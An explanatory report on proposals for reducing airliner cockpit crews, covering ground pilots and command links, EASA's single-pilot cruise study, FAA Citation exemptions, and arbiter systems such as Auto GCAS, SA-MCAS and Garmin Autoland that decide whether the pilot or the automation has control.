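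Encryption is therefore a serious source of delay only on slow links or slow computers. Operators of uncrewed aircraft already face total delays of up to a couple of seconds. Such a delay matters little when sending a new route, but a pilot trying to level the wings may keep correcting a movement that has already stopped. A varying delay is harder to handle than a constant one, and the average delay is a poor measure of safety because a single late command can matter. Driscoll had earlier designed an encryption method called BeepBeep for this kind of use, so he had an interest in showing that ordinary methods were unsuitable, but the requirement for predictable timing is sound.

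### Whether it would save money

Driscoll and colleagues estimate how many ground pilots would replace the first officers on 20 aircraft. One ground pilot might supervise five aircraft in good conditions, so 20 aircraft would need four. They add one for an aircraft that needs a pilot's full attention and another to cover breaks. Six ground pilots would then replace 20 first officers, a 70% reduction.

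That arithmetic is correct, but the estimate of the money saved is too low. It is based on a first officer's salary of $100,000, which gives a saving of $70,000 per aircraft per year, plus benefits. This counts one first officer per aircraft, but an aircraft that flies 3,500 hours a year needs about four if each may fly 900 hours. If the ground posts also need more people in the same proportion, the saving is still 70% but comes to about $280,000 per aircraft per year.

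Other parts of the estimate are optimistic. It assumes that no more than one of the 20 aircraft needs a dedicated ground pilot at a time. If each aircraft needs one for 1% of its flying time, independently of the others, two or more will need one at once about 1.7% of the time. Storms and satellite interference would make this more likely, because they affect many aircraft together. The estimate also leaves out staff to guard against a hostile ground pilot. In his slides, Driscoll suggests two independent ground crews for this. If that doubled the number of ground pilots to 12, the saving would fall to 40%.

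The equipment is the larger obstacle. Driscoll and colleagues expect redesigning an existing cockpit to cost more than its original avionics did, with the cost spread over fewer aircraft. Satellites and ground stations would add to the cost. They conclude that reduced crews do not seem economically viable for airlines, at least while existing aircraft would need conversion. This is an informed judgement, since they give no total for these costs, and the low salary figure makes it somewhat too pessimistic. A new aircraft would be cheaper to equip, partly because electronic circuit breakers are easier to control remotely. Driscoll also thinks that cargo flights, small charter aircraft and restricted routes might adopt such systems sooner.

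### What uncrewed aircraft do already

Military forces and government agencies have flown large uncrewed aircraft by command link for decades. These aircraft are an imperfect comparison for airliners because they carry no passengers, have less strict reliability requirements, and have no pilot on board to share control with. But their operators have faced the same three problems of securing the link, handling its loss, and passing control between stations.

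#### Securing the link

The American standards body RTCA has published requirements for the radios (DO-362) and for the complete command link system (DO-377), including its security. ICAO has adopted international standards for command links that apply from November 2026. A command link has to reject forged commands and recorded commands that someone has resent, and it has to be reliable enough for the flight.

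The operator of a command link might want to hide more than the commands. In 2009, US officials acknowledged that militants in Iraq had used cheap commercial software to watch unencrypted video from American drones, though nobody took control of a drone this way. On an airliner, publicly visible data about the cockpit's condition could help an attacker choose when to act. Driscoll and colleagues recount an Air France captain's claim that, while flying home from Japan, he reported an electrical fault by radio and then received a series of false instructions. He thought the sender had picked his aircraft because its crew was already busy.

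#### Losing the link

An uncrewed aircraft that loses its control link follows a plan its operators loaded in advance. It usually waits a set time in case the signal returns. It may then circle, climb to improve reception, or fly to a chosen place and land. It can also send transponder code 7400 to tell controllers the link is lost. Controllers also need to know the plan so they can keep other aircraft away from the route.

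The programmed response to a lost link can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter lost its control link during a test in Maryland, and a software fault kept it from starting its programmed return. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control from another ground station.

If an airliner loses its link to the ground pilot, a healthy pilot on board can take over. If that pilot was asleep while the ground pilot was in command, the handover comes without warning. If the pilot on board is incapacitated, the aircraft has to land by itself. An attacker can also cut the link by jamming it, so the aircraft has to be safe without the ground pilot. But if it can land safely without help, the airline has less reason to pay for a ground pilot with full control.

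#### Passing control between stations

On a long flight, one ground station may have to pass control of the aircraft to another. Both stations have to agree on which is in control, as two pilots do in a positive exchange, and the new station's settings have to match the old one's.

A US Customs and Border Protection Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 after its operators missed the last of these steps. The pilot's console had frozen, so he switched control to the one beside it. A camera operator had been using that console, where the engine lever adjusted the camera instead. When the pilot transferred control, the lever's position cut off the engine's fuel. The NTSB found that he had not used the checklist, which called for matching the levers first. Nobody was hurt.

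The two consoles were side by side, and the transfer itself worked. The new console sent the aircraft the commands its levers were set to. An airliner's ground pilot would have more controls to match, and the real levers and switches would be in a cockpit thousands of miles away. To avoid a mismatch, the aircraft could keep its current settings after a transfer until the new pilot deliberately changes something.

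### EASA's study of single-pilot cruise

EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) to study the manufacturers' proposals and assess whether a cruise with one pilot awake could be as safe as one with two. The group reviewed earlier work, surveyed pilots and ran simulator experiments, one in an A320 and one in an A350. *D-9 Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that an equal level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

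#### The pilot who is asleep

The experiments allowed 150 minutes from the moment one pilot left the cockpit until they were back on duty, including time to wake up properly. People think less clearly just after waking, and this sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. A pilot who waits that long has at most 115 minutes to sleep, and less once a briefing is included.

A pilot who has just woken can make dangerous mistakes even with a second pilot in the cockpit. Driscoll and colleagues cite an Air Canada flight on which a newly woken pilot mistook Venus for an approaching aircraft and dived to avoid it, injuring 16 people. A rule could keep the waking pilot away from the controls for a fixed time, but most pilots in the NLR's experiments found such a rule hard to follow when something had gone wrong, especially if the sleeper was the captain. People are also poor judges of whether they are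 fully awake.

More encouragingly, crews handled an engine fire after an interrupted rest as well as they did without one. This result is limited because the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, though for less than three minutes. Few crews took part, and some found it hard to start working as a team again.

A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves much less time. At 35,000 feet, a person can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds without oxygen. Rutten and colleagues doubted that a sleeping pilot could wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time. An automatic descent would help, but both pilots could lose consciousness before the aircraft reached breathable air.

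#### The pilot who is alone

The pilot left in the cockpit may also be tired. In the fatigue experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

With two pilots, each can notice that the other is unwell. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation, averaging 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could recognise the same range of problems as a second pilot. Cameras can measure how long a pilot's eyelids stay closed, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere. Having the pilot press a button regularly, as some train drivers do, shows that the pilot is awake but not that they are thinking clearly. A cabin crew member could check every 15 minutes, but would take 7.5 minutes on average to find an unconscious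 pilot, and a cargo flight may have no cabin crew.

It is hard to say how often this would matter. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *D-8 Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, report that surveyed pilots had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, about 2,000 times the rate of one per million flight hours that doctors accept for sudden incapacitation. The two figures measure different things, because the survey did not define subtle incapacitation and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness. But a system that detects only a collapse would miss most of the problems pilots notice in each other.

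The same report gives US accident data from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on aircraft with a single pilot. Those aircraft had none of the automation that manufacturers now propose, and accident records may not include single pilots who recovered in time. Even so, the data is strong evidence that the second pilot is an effective backup, and any replacement has to be as effective.

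A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected this only after the second pilot returned. Computers can check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no technology that could check every decision. They also noted that the pilot must stay strapped in for the whole period, which is about as long as healthy pilots normally go between visits to the toilet.

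#### How far the conclusion reaches

The study does not show that single-pilot cruise is dangerous, or how much it would increase the risk. Manufacturers had told Rutten and colleagues that new aircraft would detect incapacitation and help a pilot who returned from rest, but had not explained how, so the researchers could not assess these systems. Their conclusion is still reasonable, because companies that want to remove a safeguard should have to show that its replacement works.

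They also expected little economic benefit unless regulators lengthened the hours that pilots may work. Without that change, two pilots who took turns sleeping would still reach their duty limit and could not fly much longer routes. The researchers found no sign that regulators planned to change the limits. Since the proposal aimed to send fewer pilots on long flights, this removes much of the commercial reason for it.

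### The response to the study

The result did not surprise EASA, which had already decided that the cockpit would have to change before crews could be reduced. It now intends to develop and evaluate new cockpit technology on flights with two pilots. If a future "Smart Cockpit" can reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness and prevent security threats, EASA may look again at smaller crews. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) says the agency set out this approach in its safety plan that January, five months before the study ended.

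This order of work is better because a colleague is there to notice if a system for detecting drowsy pilots gives false alarms or misses cases. Researchers can also compare the system's results with that colleague's observations over many ordinary flights. The system could make today's flights safer, whether or not airlines reduce their crews.

Pilots' unions welcomed the study but did not consider the matter closed. The European Cockpit Association called it a "reality check" and warned that the motives for cutting crews remained, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reproduces a statement, which it attributes to the international pilots' federation IFALPA, that described the outcome as validating pilots' concerns but not as a final verdict.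 Airbus acknowledged the findings. It said it expected pilots to "remain at the heart of operations", with a well-rested human in command for the foreseeable future, but this wording does not specify how many pilots would be awake.

EASA said it had no timetable for changing the rules and did not foresee single-pilot airliners within the next decade. Its published position was the same in June 2026. Airliners in Europe therefore still need two pilots, except during short periods such as controlled rest, when one may nap for up to 45 minutes.

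### The Citation exemptions

The FAA certified several older models of the Cessna Citation 500 series, a family of small business jets, for two pilots, but from 1984 it granted exemptions that let suitably trained pilots fly them alone. At the time, it had no data showing that this was less safe.

The FAA ended its single-pilot training exemptions in September 2026. Its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives three reasons. First, a review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, training in unsuitable devices and improper tests, some with falsified records. The FAA withdrew or declined to extend the exemptions of 13 of the 14 training providers in one category. Second, the exempted jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as similar Citations certified for one pilot. Third, the exemptions belonged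 to the training providers, which had no further contact with pilots after they qualified. If a provider lost its exemption, its former students might not know that they could no longer fly alone.

The FAA mentions two fatal accidents. In May 2025, a Citation crashed near San Diego, killing the six people on board and injuring eight on the ground. The pilot had received an improper test six months earlier. In December 2025, seven people died in a crash at Statesville, North Carolina. According to AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*, the pilot's son, also a pilot, was on board but was not qualified as the required second pilot. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause for either accident, so neither is yet evidence that a qualified second pilot would have prevented the crash.

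The accident rate is also open to dispute, because the FAA divided accidents by the number of aircraft instead of by hours flown. If the exempted jets flew twice as many hours as the others, their rate per hour would be the same. The models also differ in age and equipment. AVweb's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* reports that two groups representing operators and pilots asked for the underlying data and a delay of at least 90 days. The evidence of poor training and oversight is stronger and does not depend on comparing accident rates.

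This decision concerns small jets without ground pilots, so it does not settle whether an airliner could fly with a ground pilot. It does show that pilots may fly alone only while they keep up the required training and checks. Like EASA, the FAA considered whether the alternative provides an equivalent level of safety. In October, its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said he was open to restoring single-pilot flights with extra training and modified aircraft if they met that test, according to AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*. The FAA had not changed its policy by then.

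## Programs that decide who has control, 2014 to 2026

A lone pilot who collapses cannot hand over control, and a ground pilot may be out of radio contact. In such cases, an onboard program called an arbiter can monitor the human and the automation and give control to one of them. The US Air Force has used an arbiter in its F-16 fighters since 2014, and another can land a small aircraft when its pilot cannot. Researchers have also proposed arbiters for cases where it is unclear whether the pilot or the automation is wrong.

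### The F-16's ground-collision avoidance

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in his F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him three times from another aircraft. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

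A pilot who has blacked out cannot respond to a warning, and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) puts the incapacitation after such a blackout at 28 seconds. Pilots also hit the ground because they are disoriented or concentrating on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

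#### When it acts

Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain and starts the manoeuvre when the path comes within a safety buffer of the ground. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so the system has to wait until a conscious pilot would already have pulled up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground at various speeds and angles and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the engineers do not count an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could succeed.

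This timing also removes the need to detect whether the pilot is conscious, which the researchers studying single-pilot cruise found difficult. A pilot whose aircraft is still diving that late needs help, whatever the reason.

#### How the pilot can cancel it

The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. A setting for low flying reduces the safety buffer, which gives less protection. The system does not act during landing or refuelling, at very low speed, or when equipment it depends on has failed.

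The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. It also leaves the pilot with ultimate authority, so Auto GCAS could not stop a pilot who wanted to crash.

#### Saves and false activations

Before the system entered service, the Air Force expected it to save ten people and 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining life, DefenceTalk reported. The Air Force began fitting it in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By May 2020, Lockheed Martin counted ten pilots and nine aircraft saved, in a message reproduced by Defence Blog. That count comes from a company that helped develop the system, but the 2016 rescue is on video and is hard to explain unless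 the system saved the pilot.

There seems to be no public count of false activations. Air Force Reserve Command says testers have worked on fixes for problems found in service, but it does not say whether those problems included unnecessary pull-ups. The number matters because even one false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, according to one pilot interviewed by researchers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pilot needs rescuing once in 100,000 flight hours and the system acts wrongly once in 10,000. Pilots would then experience ten false pull-ups for every rescue.

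The Air Force added Auto GCAS to the F-35 in 2019 and was still upgrading the F-16 version in May 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

### Run-time assurance step by step

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, a four-part method for using a controller that nobody can fully verify. On the F-16, that controller is the pilot, but in other systems it could be a neural network, whose behaviour engineers cannot yet prove safe in general.

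1. The untrusted controller does the normal flying and proposes each command.
2. A simple backup controller, which engineers have checked thoroughly, can carry out one or a few recovery manoeuvres.
3. A monitor works out whether the backup could still keep the aircraft safe if it took control now.
4. A switching rule lets the proposed command through while there is enough margin, and gives control to the backup before the margin runs out. A separate condition determines when the untrusted controller gets control back.

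The monitor has to check whether the aircraft can stay safe, not just whether it is safe at this moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but it can no longer brake in time. If the car's speed is *v*, its maximum deceleration is *a* and its distance from the wall is *d*, it can stop in time only if *v*² is no more than 2*ad*. The switching rule has to act while this condition still holds, with some allowance for delay.

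#### An illustration of the margin

This example uses invented figures and is much simpler than the real calculation. Suppose a recovery takes half a second to begin and then accelerates the aircraft upwards at 100 feet per second squared, about three times the acceleration of gravity. An aircraft descending at 400 feet per second falls 200 feet during the delay and another 800 feet (400² divided by 200) before it stops descending, so it has to start its recovery at least 1,000 feet above the ground. At that speed, an aircraft that starts its recovery 1.5 seconds earlier starts it 600 feet higher.

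| Descent rate in feet per second | Lowest height for a successful recovery | Height 1.5 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 600 feet | 1,050 feet |
| 400 | 1,000 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 500 | 1,500 feet | 2,250 feet |

The monitor should act somewhere between the two heights in each row. A fixed trigger at 1,600 feet would interrupt the slowest aircraft more than three seconds before the last moment, but the fastest only 0.2 seconds before it, so the monitor has to predict the recovery instead of relying on altitude alone. Its data also has to be accurate. At 400 feet per second, a map that puts the ground 300 feet too low would use up half of the 1.5 seconds.

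#### What the backup has to achieve

A recovery manoeuvre must also end somewhere safe. An aeroplane can't stop as a car can, so its backup might end by circling clear of terrain. Auto GCAS can return control to the pilot after the pull-up, but this helps only if the pilot has regained consciousness or the aircraft is on a safe path.

Switching to a backup can be abrupt, so newer designs change the pilot's or computer's command only as much as safety requires. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies one such method, control barrier functions, to the VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. However, these designs need more calculation and are harder for a pilot to predict than a single familiar manoeuvre.

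### When to call the pilot back

An arbiter can also decide when the automation should give control to a human. Today's autopilots often disengage only when they can no longer function, as on Air France 447. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, proposed using the actuators' remaining capacity as an earlier sign of trouble. If an elevator can move 20° and the autopilot is using 15°, a quarter of the elevator's capacity remains. Their program calls the pilot when this capacity changes much faster than in ordinary flight.

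The timing was tested on 15 people, one of them a pilot, using a laptop and a joystick. Participants had to keep a dot inside a moving circle after a sudden failure made the simulated aircraft slower to respond. A sound signaled when to take control. Lower numbers in the table are better.

| Alert | Delay after failure | Tracking error | Increase in error around the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert, autopilot only | Not applicable | 478 | Not given |
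| Immediate | 0 seconds | 354 | 82 |
| Based on capacity | 1.1 seconds | 348 | 26 |
| Late | 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 |

The capacity-based alert gave the smoothest transfer, but tracking error was not clearly different from that with an immediate alert. In a second test, with a milder failure and only three participants, the capacity-based alert did not make the transfer smoother.

The experiment supports alerting the pilot early, but the participants had an easy task. They knew they would have to take over, heard a clear signal, and responded in about a second without diagnosing anything. The researchers had also calculated the alert times in advance, so the experiment did not test whether the program could recognise failures reliably in flight.

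#### Helping the autopilot instead

In a second design, the autopilot kept flying and the human adjusted how hard it worked the actuators. Working them less hard preserved capacity for the next failure but made the aircraft follow its commands less closely. Ten people from the first experiment tried this on a simulated F-16 whose controls lost 80% and then 85% of their effectiveness. The human and autopilot together followed the commanded path better than any of three autopilots working alone.

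This is an attractive alternative to a sudden handover because nobody has to start flying a damaged aircraft by hand. But the researchers had taught participants suitable settings for each level of damage, coloured lines on the screen showed how severe each failure was, and the program supplied a numerical estimate of the damage. A real crew would have to work out much of this themselves, when Bainbridge would expect them to be least prepared.

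### SA-MCAS: choosing whom to believe

Auto GCAS is designed on the assumption that its sensors are right and the pilot may be wrong. The 737 MAX accidents showed the danger of automation that relies on faulty sensors. *Is Boeing 737-MAX Still Safe?* (Curran, Kennings and Shin, 2023) argues that Boeing first gave MCAS too much authority and then returned too much of it to the pilot. The paper's design, SA-MCAS, has an arbiter that decides during the flight whether to follow MCAS or the pilot.

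The arbiter checks each sensor against others. It estimates the aircraft's pitch from how fast the altitude is changing, then estimates the angle of attack from the pitch. Curran and colleagues fitted both relationships to part of a set of 1,158 simulated flights. If the measured angle differs too much from the estimate, the arbiter treats the reading as false and gives the pilot control. If the reading looks right and the aircraft is close to a stall, MCAS can push the nose down.

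In simulation, the arbiter chose correctly in every case with a false angle-of-attack reading, including sudden jumps, constant offsets and slow drifts. It did less well when the pilot was at fault. In 180 simulated flights, a scripted pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. All 180 crashed with Boeing's revised MCAS, while SA-MCAS saved 68. It saved 28 of the 36 flights in which the pilot pulled up latest and highest, but none of the 36 in which the pilot pulled up earliest and lowest. MCAS moves only the horizontal tail, so it could not stop the pilot from using the elevators.

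The comparison shows that the repaired MCAS does not prevent a pilot from deliberately stalling and crashing the aircraft. It is somewhat unfair to Boeing, which did not add MCAS to overpower such a pilot.

The perfect result with false sensors also calls for caution, because the relationships came from normal manoeuvres and a real upset can break them. Air France 447 fell with an angle of attack above 40° although its nose was not pointing steeply up. An arbiter trained on normal flights might reject a true reading like that in an emergency. Some of the sensors are also not independent. An airliner calculates its altitude from air pressure, so one blocked port could corrupt both the pressure and altitude values and make them appear to confirm each other.

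Curran and colleagues did not test cases in which the pilot and the automation were both wrong. They recommend letting pilots disable SA-MCAS if it malfunctions, which would give them final authority again.

### Flip-Team: when an override might not work

Some of the earlier accidents showed that pressing a button does not always give a human control. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models this uncertainty mathematically. At each step, either the human or the automation has control. The human can try to take over alone, which succeeds with probability *p*, or both can agree to a transfer, which always succeeds. The model penalizes poor control and the effort of switching. The aim is to find the choices with the lowest total penalty.

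Suppose that leaving the automation in control would cost *D* more in the future than giving control to the human. An attempted override costs the human *h* and saves *pD* on average, where *p* is the chance that the override succeeds. An agreed transfer saves all of *D* but costs *h* plus *a*, the automation's own switching cost. The table uses the costs from one of Banik and Hovakimyan's examples (*h* = 0.35 and *a* = 0.2), with *p* = 0.7 and illustrative values of *D*.

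| Extra cost of leaving the automation in control (*D*) | Net saving from attempted override | Net saving from agreed transfer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.07 | −0.15 | Leave the automation in control |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Attempt an override |
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.45 | Agree on a transfer |

The main result is a set of thresholds for these choices. Taking over is justified only if the benefit exceeds the penalty for switching, so being slightly better than the automation is not enough. The more reliable the override, the smaller the benefit needed to justify it. In the example, the human should never attempt an override alone if its chance of success is below about 64%.

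However, the published thresholds seem to contain a mistake, because they do not directly compare an agreed transfer with leaving the automation in control. With the same costs, a 40% chance of a successful override and *D* at 0.5, they select an agreed transfer, although its cost of 0.55 exceeds the 0.5 it would save. Directly comparing the costs of all the options avoids this.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated car staying in its lane, not on an aircraft. Switching control reduced the worst-case cost by almost 19% compared with leaving the automation in control throughout. But leaving the human in control throughout reduced it by nearly 18%, so most of the gain came from having the better driver rather than from switching.

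The model also assumes that the human and the automation have the same objective and that everyone knows the chance of a successful override. The first assumption excludes hijackers and hostile pilots. The second would be hard to meet in an emergency, because the fault that makes a takeover necessary may also lower the chance that the takeover succeeds.

### Garmin's Autoland

Garmin, an American avionics company, sells Autoland, a system that takes control of a small aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly. The FAA first certified an aircraft with Autoland in 2020. A passenger can start the system by pressing a guarded button, or it can start by itself if the pilot appears unresponsive. It chooses an airport based on the weather, runway, terrain and remaining fuel, then flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. On the way, it broadcasts an emergency message to air traffic controllers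 and shows the passengers what is happening.

An occupant can cancel Autoland by pressing the autopilot disconnect button on the controls or the autopilot key on the panel. This lets a pilot who has recovered take over at once, but a frightened passenger could also press the button by accident. If that happens, the display explains how to start Autoland again.

The first reported use of Autoland in an emergency was on 20 December 2025. A twin-engined Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland took control and landed it safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. The system broadcast an automated radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were still able to fly. According to the operator, the system engaged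 automatically because of the pressure loss. The pilots chose to leave it on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed.

This is good evidence that Autoland can complete a real emergency flight, but not that it can tell whether a pilot is incapacitated. Low cabin pressure is a reasonable trigger, since a pilot without oxygen may have only seconds to act. A mistaken activation is tolerable if a healthy pilot can easily cancel it. The false radio message is a smaller problem, although it could lead controllers to assume nobody on board can answer.

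### EASA's rules for machine learning

Auto GCAS follows rules that engineers wrote and can inspect. A controller that learned its behaviour from data is harder to check. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes run-time assurance as the most likely way to certify such controllers in the near term. The standards body ASTM has published recommendations for this approach.

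By autumn 2026, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, had no binding rule specifically on overriding machine learning in the cockpit. It published its first proposed rules on artificial intelligence in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The proposal sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, which a second proposal will adapt to particular areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, but EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

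A 2024 EASA concept paper classifies systems by how much authority the human keeps. The human has full authority over a system that gives advice or carries out tasks under direction, and partial authority over one that makes some decisions under supervision. At the highest levels of automation, the human steps in only after an alert or does not supervise the system at all. In June 2026, EASA extended its detailed guidance to these levels, which it calls advanced automation, and said the user of such a system might be remote or absent.

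The EU's AI Act also affects these rules, because lawmakers must take its requirements for high-risk systems into account when they regulate AI safety components in aircraft. One requirement is that the people overseeing a system can override its output and stop it in a safe state. A pilot can override advice on a screen by ignoring it, but stopping a system that is flying the aircraft is safe only if a ready pilot or a trusted backup takes control.

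### Does the arbiter become the weak point?

An arbiter is an additional component that can take control from a healthy pilot or fail to take it from an unconscious one. An attacker who took control of the arbiter would not need to defeat the pilot and the autopilot separately. Driscoll and colleagues' argument about ultimate authority also applies to arbiters.

Hobbs and colleagues reply that the arbiter can be much simpler than the controllers it supervises. Engineers can verify a monitor and a single recovery manoeuvre without understanding everything a pilot or neural network might do, and they don't have to repeat that work each time the main controller changes. The mathematical proof of the seL4 kernel shows that a small program can be verified to this standard, and isolating the arbiter could protect it from faults in other software.

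The reply is convincing for the program but doesn't cover the data it uses. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. A false position could mislead it in the same ways it could mislead an airliner's terrain warning system. Hobbs and colleagues give the example that false attitude data could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its data and equipment and does not act if it finds a failure. This protects integrity but reduces availability, and an attacker who could cause such a failure might switch the protection off.

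How simple an arbiter can be also depends on what it has to decide. Engineers can use physics to calculate whether an aircraft can still avoid the ground, and they can test the answer. SA-MCAS has to determine whether a pilot or a sensor is more trustworthy, which takes more data and more assumptions about normal flight. An arbiter that had to recognise a hostile pilot would need to infer intentions, and no proof about its code could show that it inferred them correctly.

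A cancel button limits the damage from a wrong decision only if someone is awake and has time to press it, and there may not be time close to the ground. Designers can reduce this risk by choosing a backup manoeuvre that does little harm if it starts by mistake. An unnecessary climb is usually survivable, so an arbiter that can only pull up is easier to trust than one that can fly the aircraft anywhere.
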